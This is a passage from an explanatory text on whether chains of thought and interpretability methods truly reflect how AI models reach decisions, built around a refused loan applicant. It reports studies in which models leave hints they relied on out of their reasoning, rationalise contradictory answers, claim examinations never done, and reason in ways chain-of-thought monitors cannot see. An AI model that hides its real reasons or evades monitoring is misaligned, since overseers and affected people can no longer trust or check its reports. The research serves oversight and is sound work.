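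Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but any short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a bank that sent an applicant only the model's final answer could omit a reason that was in the bank's own records.

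Training models to reason at length seems to help. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On the professor hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 82% and the chat model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 44%.

Some newer models ignore the hints, which makes the test less informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. Using leaked answers less often is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the model's written reasoning would reveal an influence that nobody had planted.

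### Opposite questions that get the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for reasons that models left out of their written reasoning, without planting any themselves. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A, so each pair had one correct "yes" and one correct "no".

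In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was further south, the model wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was further south, it wrote that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. Each argument looks reasonable to someone who sees only one of the two. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

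The researchers gave 4,834 pairs of questions to each of 15 leading models and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% |
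| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The evidence that the models were rationalising is only preliminary, because the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and the chain of thought might then accurately report reasoning from a wrong fact. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, for example when it gave the same film two release dates. But in about 18%, only the argument changed, as in the river example. Probes could also partly detect the lean towards "yes" or "no" in the activations before the reasoning began.

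Some of the apparent unfaithfulness came from ambiguous questions. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell to their present range after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous pairs. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet more room to reason slightly increased its rate. With a short limit, it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with a long one it sometimes invented facts to support an answer.

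The test detects only reasons that produce contradictory answers, so the low rates for the best models do not mean that the rest of their reasoning was faithful. For example, the test would miss a loan model that always counted a certain postcode against applicants and never mentioned it, because its answers would be consistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues found a different problem in mathematics, where a model can give the right answer with an argument that does not support it. One competition problem asks for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. The text contains no such examination, so something other than the written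 argument must have led to the answer. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues object to treating chains of thought as a way to interpret models. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did this. The share was higher among medical papers (38%) and papers on autonomous systems (63%), though these groups contained only 42 and 27 papers.

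The experiments give their objection a solid basis. A chain of thought can omit the hint that changed an answer, and can describe an examination that never took place. Its step-by-step form can also mislead, because a model may work on several steps at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 along several paths in parallel. A doctor who reads an orderly list of reasons for a diagnosis may therefore trust it more than the evidence warrants. Reading more carefully won't let her distinguish a good argument for a correct diagnosis from a justification written afterwards, because the two can have exactly the same wording.

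METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a reply in August 2025, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR agreed that people can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it thought that requiring the text to report every step is too high a standard for most safety work, because a developer looking for misbehaviour needs only enough information to detect it. METR therefore recommends treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a story about its reasoning.

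A model can use a hint like "a professor thinks the answer is C" without writing anything, because the hint already contains the answer. METR instead studied clues to questions that models could not otherwise answer, including clues that took written reasoning to use. For example, a clue might give the answer as the result of a long calculation. A model that can't do the calculation in its activations has to write down the intermediate results, and anyone who reads them will see that it used the clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when models needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that they had used it.

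Barez and colleagues are right that a chain of thought is not automatically an explanation, and METR is right that it can still contain reliable evidence. The algebra results fit both views, because the model depended on its text for hard questions and barely used it for easy ones. Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly conclude that the text is more useful for exposing bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning. A wrong debt figure in a chain of thought gives the bank good grounds to look again, but even if all the figures are correct, the bank still doesn't know whether something else affected the decision.

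METR's result is less reassuring in the loan applicant's case. A large model can easily compare a few facts about her and could decide without writing anything, so its written reasoning is especially likely to justify the decision rather than show how the model reached it. A chain of thought would be better evidence of how the model had worked through 300 pages of company accounts.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that chains of thought can be unfaithful but argues that people take this point much too far. As Arcuschin and colleagues summarise the argument, other explanation methods also struggle to be faithful, and they express less. For example, an attribution of "debt −7" may depend on an unstated baseline and gives no reasoning.

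### The growth of unwritten reasoning

METR's argument applies only to tks that a model can't do without writing, and newer models can do more tasks in their activations alone. An early sign came in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of the tasks models can complete with no chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that it solved, with no written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, against about 6 minutes for earlier models.

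OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported the change in their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes tests of how much the model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the chain of thought contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. When Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aims in December 2026, one reason it gave was that models were solving harder problems without written reasoning.

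Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, identified two causes. One is better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word fragment in ordinary text. Developers measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If p is always 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if p is always 0.2, it is 5. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing it down. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The finding is awkward for developers because lower perplexity is one of their main goals.

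The other cause is architecture. Astra reportedly passes its activations through the same layers more than once, which allows more steps before the model has to write anything. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that the repetition itself is not the problem. A 32-layer network that runs through its layers twice has room for as many steps as an ordinary 64-layer network. The 100-layer model in the earlier example had room for five steps of 20 layers each. Running through its layers twice would give it room for ten, so a six-step calculation would no longer have to appear in the text.

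In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several laboratories warned that readable reasoning might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. One of the researchers, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned after Astra's release against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

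Training can also make the written reasoning more informative. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method that teaches models to mention the cues they use, which reduced undetected influence from 88% to 6%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a more general approach that doesn't require anyone to list the cues. It rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about that output. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants. Before reading the text, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about each decision, the same as for a coin toss. If the text lets her predict decisions with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

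They tested this on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, for example because training had compressed them, and all three improved. In other models, the training made the text more relevant to the final answer. But a reader can predict a decision without knowing the reason for it. A chain of thought that consisted only of "I will refuse this loan" would provide the full bit of information about the decision but no reason for it.

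## Testing whether an account of the path is true

An attribution, a traced circuit or a chain of thought can each give the refused applicant a reason that is believable but wrong. She can't compare the reason with the network's true path, because nobody has a readable copy of it. Researchers therefore have to check an account indirectly, and it makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work.

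### A network that has learned nothing

Suppose somebody replaces the loan network's nine parameters with random numbers and runs the explanation program again. If the program still reports that her debt was too high, the report can't depend on anything the bank's network learned. A program that named whichever figure was furthest from average would behave this way, even though its reports might sound sensible for years.

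Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this control on heatmaps for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps of the plain gradient changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomized. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, partly because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, also produced images much like some of the heatmaps.

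The result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. A hospital should therefore run the control on the kind of images it uses rather than rely on a method's general reputation.

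Newer methods also do poorly on the same control, a comparison with a randomised model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. Another model read a short description of each feature and had to recognise the texts in which the words that activated the feature were marked. It often did about as well with features from the random copies as with features from the trained models, especially for the larger models.

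Those descriptions can still be true. A random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activations, so a feature that responds to a single word is easy to find and describe. A high readability score is therefore poor evidence that the features reveal anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that the number of different words activating each feature grew in the later layers of the trained models but not in the random copies.

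Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead, for example by holding its directions close to their random starting values. The randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit facts, the randomised autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

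*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond because the usual analysis ran many tests without correcting for chance. A thousand tests at the 5% level will produce about 50 false alarms. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights, where a probe could partly predict whether a film review was positive.

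The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of a survey. Researchers would report how much the explanation varies with the data and settings, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how the method performs on random networks. The last comparison can take little computation. If a method scores higher on the trained network than on all of 20 randomised copies, the probability of that result by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, since an explanation can depend on what a network learned and still describe it wrongly.

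### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

A circuit might also be a real part of the path but leave out most of it. To find out, researchers keep the circuit's components and replace all the others, usually with activations from a different input. They then measure how strongly the output still favours the right answer over a wrong one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, use this faithfulness score:

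faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

"Full" is the result for the whole network, "ablated" is the result with every component replaced, and "circuit" is the result with only the circuit intact. If the full network gives 3.5, the ablated network 0.5 and the circuit 3.2, the score is (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, which means the circuit reproduces 90% of the difference that the network's components make.

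A circuit can score 0.9 and still make large errors on individual prompts, because the 3.2 is normally an average over many prompts. A circuit that gave 6.4 on half the prompts and 0 on the others would get the same score.

The score also depends on the replacement values. For example, the surplus neuron could be the proposed circuit for the refused applicant, whose full score is 1. The comparison people below earn 50,000, as she does.

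| Source of the replacement values | Ablated | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who owes 10,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Someone who owes 20,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Zeros | 0 | 4 | 4.00 |

The formula gives a score as high as 4.00 because the circuit leaves out the neuron that counted against her. In every row, the circuit alone would approve the loan that the bank refused. Mueller and colleagues therefore also measure the score's distance from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, where 0 is a perfect match.

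Replacing components also gives the remaining ones inputs they would never get in normal use, so a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic search methods had found in real language models. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

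In a separate test, researchers altered a published circuit for completing a range of years. Replacing the other components' activations with those from different prompts led to the wrong preference in 4.4% of pairs, but replacing them with zeros led to it in 53.4%. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96.

The percentages make some of these errors look more serious than they are. The faithfulness score used the full distribution of output probabilities, while the researchers' reference measure counted only final answers, and two such measures will sometimes disagree about similar circuits. The reference measure also involved replacing components, so it doesn't directly show the true path. But the result from replacing components with zeros is too large to dismiss, and researchers should report faithfulness scores for more than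 one kind of replacement.

### Several accounts that fit equally well

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. Suppose a network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. It could compute

h1 = a + b

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

h3 = max(0, a − b)

h4 = max(0, b − a)

output = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·(h3 + h4)

and answer "yes" if the output is above ¼. The neurons h1 and h2 test for "at least one, but not both". The neurons h3 and h4 test for "a without b, or b without a". Each pair contributes ½ when the answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", so either pair gives all the right answers with the other switched off. Two researchers could each find a perfect circuit and disagree about how the network works.

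Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such accounts for a network trained on the same task, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to label the neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 accounts in total.

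They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. This test is stricter because copying those neurons' activations from one input to another must change the output exactly as the procedure predicts. Even so, 159 arrangements passed perfectly, including some for each procedure. In further experiments, the typical number of accounts grew steeply as the layers widened, and no network had only one circuit with one labelling.

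One reply is that several descriptions can be true at once. The neuron h1 has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. It can be labelled "at least one" if values above ½ count as "true", or "both" if only values above 1½ do. Both labels are rough versions of a better one, "the number of inputs that are 1". Some of the 45,000 accounts may likewise be rough versions of the same description. Physicists also use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions.

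Méloux and colleagues accept that people with different purposes can use different explanations, but they fixed the purpose and the kind of explanation, so their accounts do compete. This matters when an account claims that the network relies on one circuit alone. In the four-neuron example, h1 and h2 can produce the answer, but the network does not rely on them alone, because the answers would stay right if they were switched off. If two routes in a bank's network each led to a refusal, one through the applicant's debt and the other through her postcode, a circuit for the debt route could get a perfect score, even though she could repay the debt and still be refused the loan.

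Nobody knows how common such duplicates are in large models. Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks with two inputs, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of accounts. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. In their experiments, choosing the simplest account still left more than one. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of accounts that fit, or finding an intervention for which their predictions differ.

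### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check an account of how a trained language model works. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method provides provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers can instead build a network whose mechanism they already know. To make each network in InterpBench, a collection of this kind, they write a short program, such as one that tracks the fraction of letters so far that are "x", and convert it directly into weights. They then train a second network to carry out each step in the same component as the first, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

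Mueller and colleagues planted a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They used the AUC to score how well each method ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it. They also tested the methods on the same task in GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown and only faithfulness can be measured:

| Method | AUC on the planted circuit | Distance from perfect faithfulness in GPT-2 |
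|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating those effects from slopes | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaging slopes over intermediate activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching every connection got the best faithfulness score in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. The two results come from different networks, and the researchers ran the patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Still, a method can get an excellent faithfulness score and be poor at finding a known mechanism.

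In a later competition on the benchmark, teams improved the faithfulness results by combining several methods or by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives no planted-circuit score for the new methods, so it is unclear whether those methods also recover mechanisms better.

A planted answer also helps to interpret failures, because if a network was built to compute in a known way, a failed test must be the method's fault. In a trained model, the cause can be unclear. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add. If a model does, replacing its carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change its answer from 42 to 32. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, the best method's swaps had the expected effect in at most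 65% of cases. The method may have missed the neurons that hold the carry, or the model may add in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations of 100 numbers each, made by combining about 20 features from a known list of 3,200, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, which would normally pass for a good result. But three found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

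After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this work to AI agents, using 84 planted circuits with 163 components. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common role. Another agent correctly described the whole task for 83% of the circuits. The agents' detailed descriptions of components were much weaker, and the highest average score was 0.59 out of 1. The better agents usually started with reasonable guesses but made mistakes when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

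These circuits average only about two components. A method that fails on them is unlikely to be reliable on a large model, but one that works on them may still fail on a large model.

### Predicting new cases

A true account should help someone to predict what the network will do next. In the usual test, a predictor sees one decision and guesses the network's answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as

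gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so it has removed 30% of the errors.

In one study, 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answers for cases that differed in one or two facts. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

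*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to tools that read activations, using cases largely from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was shown a short piece of code that defined a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently caused the errors.

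An AI agent predicted whether such edits would change the model's behaviour no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a model trained to answer questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't count against using these tools to choose what to intervene on.

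Most of these predictors are language models, which can use explanations too long for a person to hold in mind. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the two-stage test with people as well.

An account can also predict very well and still be false about the path. Take 60 loan applicants, one for each combination of an income from 10,000 to 100,000 and a debt from 0 to 50,000, in steps of 10,000. The loan network approves 35 of them, so always predicting approval gives 25 errors. The rule "approve if income is at least twice the debt" gives only 2, which removes 23/25 = 0.92 of those errors. Yet the network decides by calculating a surplus and an excess debt, and never compares income with twice the debt.

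### How short an account can be

The rule may be good enough anyway, depending on its use. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page, and the more freely a summary rewords its source, the more unfaithful sentences it tends to contain. He proposes looking for the account with the lowest weighted sum of its error and its size. With the number of rules or formulas as the size, this is

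share of decisions it gets wrong + λ × size

| Account of the loan network | Size | Wrong, out of 60 | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Approve if income is at least twice the debt | 1 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The three formulas | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The number λ represents how much accuracy a reader would give up for a shorter account, and no experiment can determine it. A manager who wants to estimate how many loans the bank will approve can use the one-line rule, but the refused applicant should not, because following it would lead her to repay 5,000 when 2,000 is enough.

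The applicant could instead use an equally short account that covers fewer people, such as the one-line formula that gives exact scores for applicants like her. An account is good enough when it covers the cases its user cares about and its errors in those cases are too small to change what the user does. Whoever supplies the account should therefore state which cases it covers and how large its errors are.

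### A checklist

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Run the same method on networks with random parameters. | The account looks just as good. |
| Keep the named parts and replace the rest, in more than one way. | The output changes, or the score depends heavily on the replacement. |
| Switch off the named parts and keep the rest. | The decision stays the same. |
| Search for a different account that passes the same tests. | One turns up, and no experiment has separated the two. |
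| Try the method on a network with a planted mechanism. | It misses real steps or reports false ones. |
| Predict new cases before running them. | The predictions are no better than without the account. |
| Ask which cases the account covers and how large its errors are. | Nobody has measured them, or the errors could change what the user does. |
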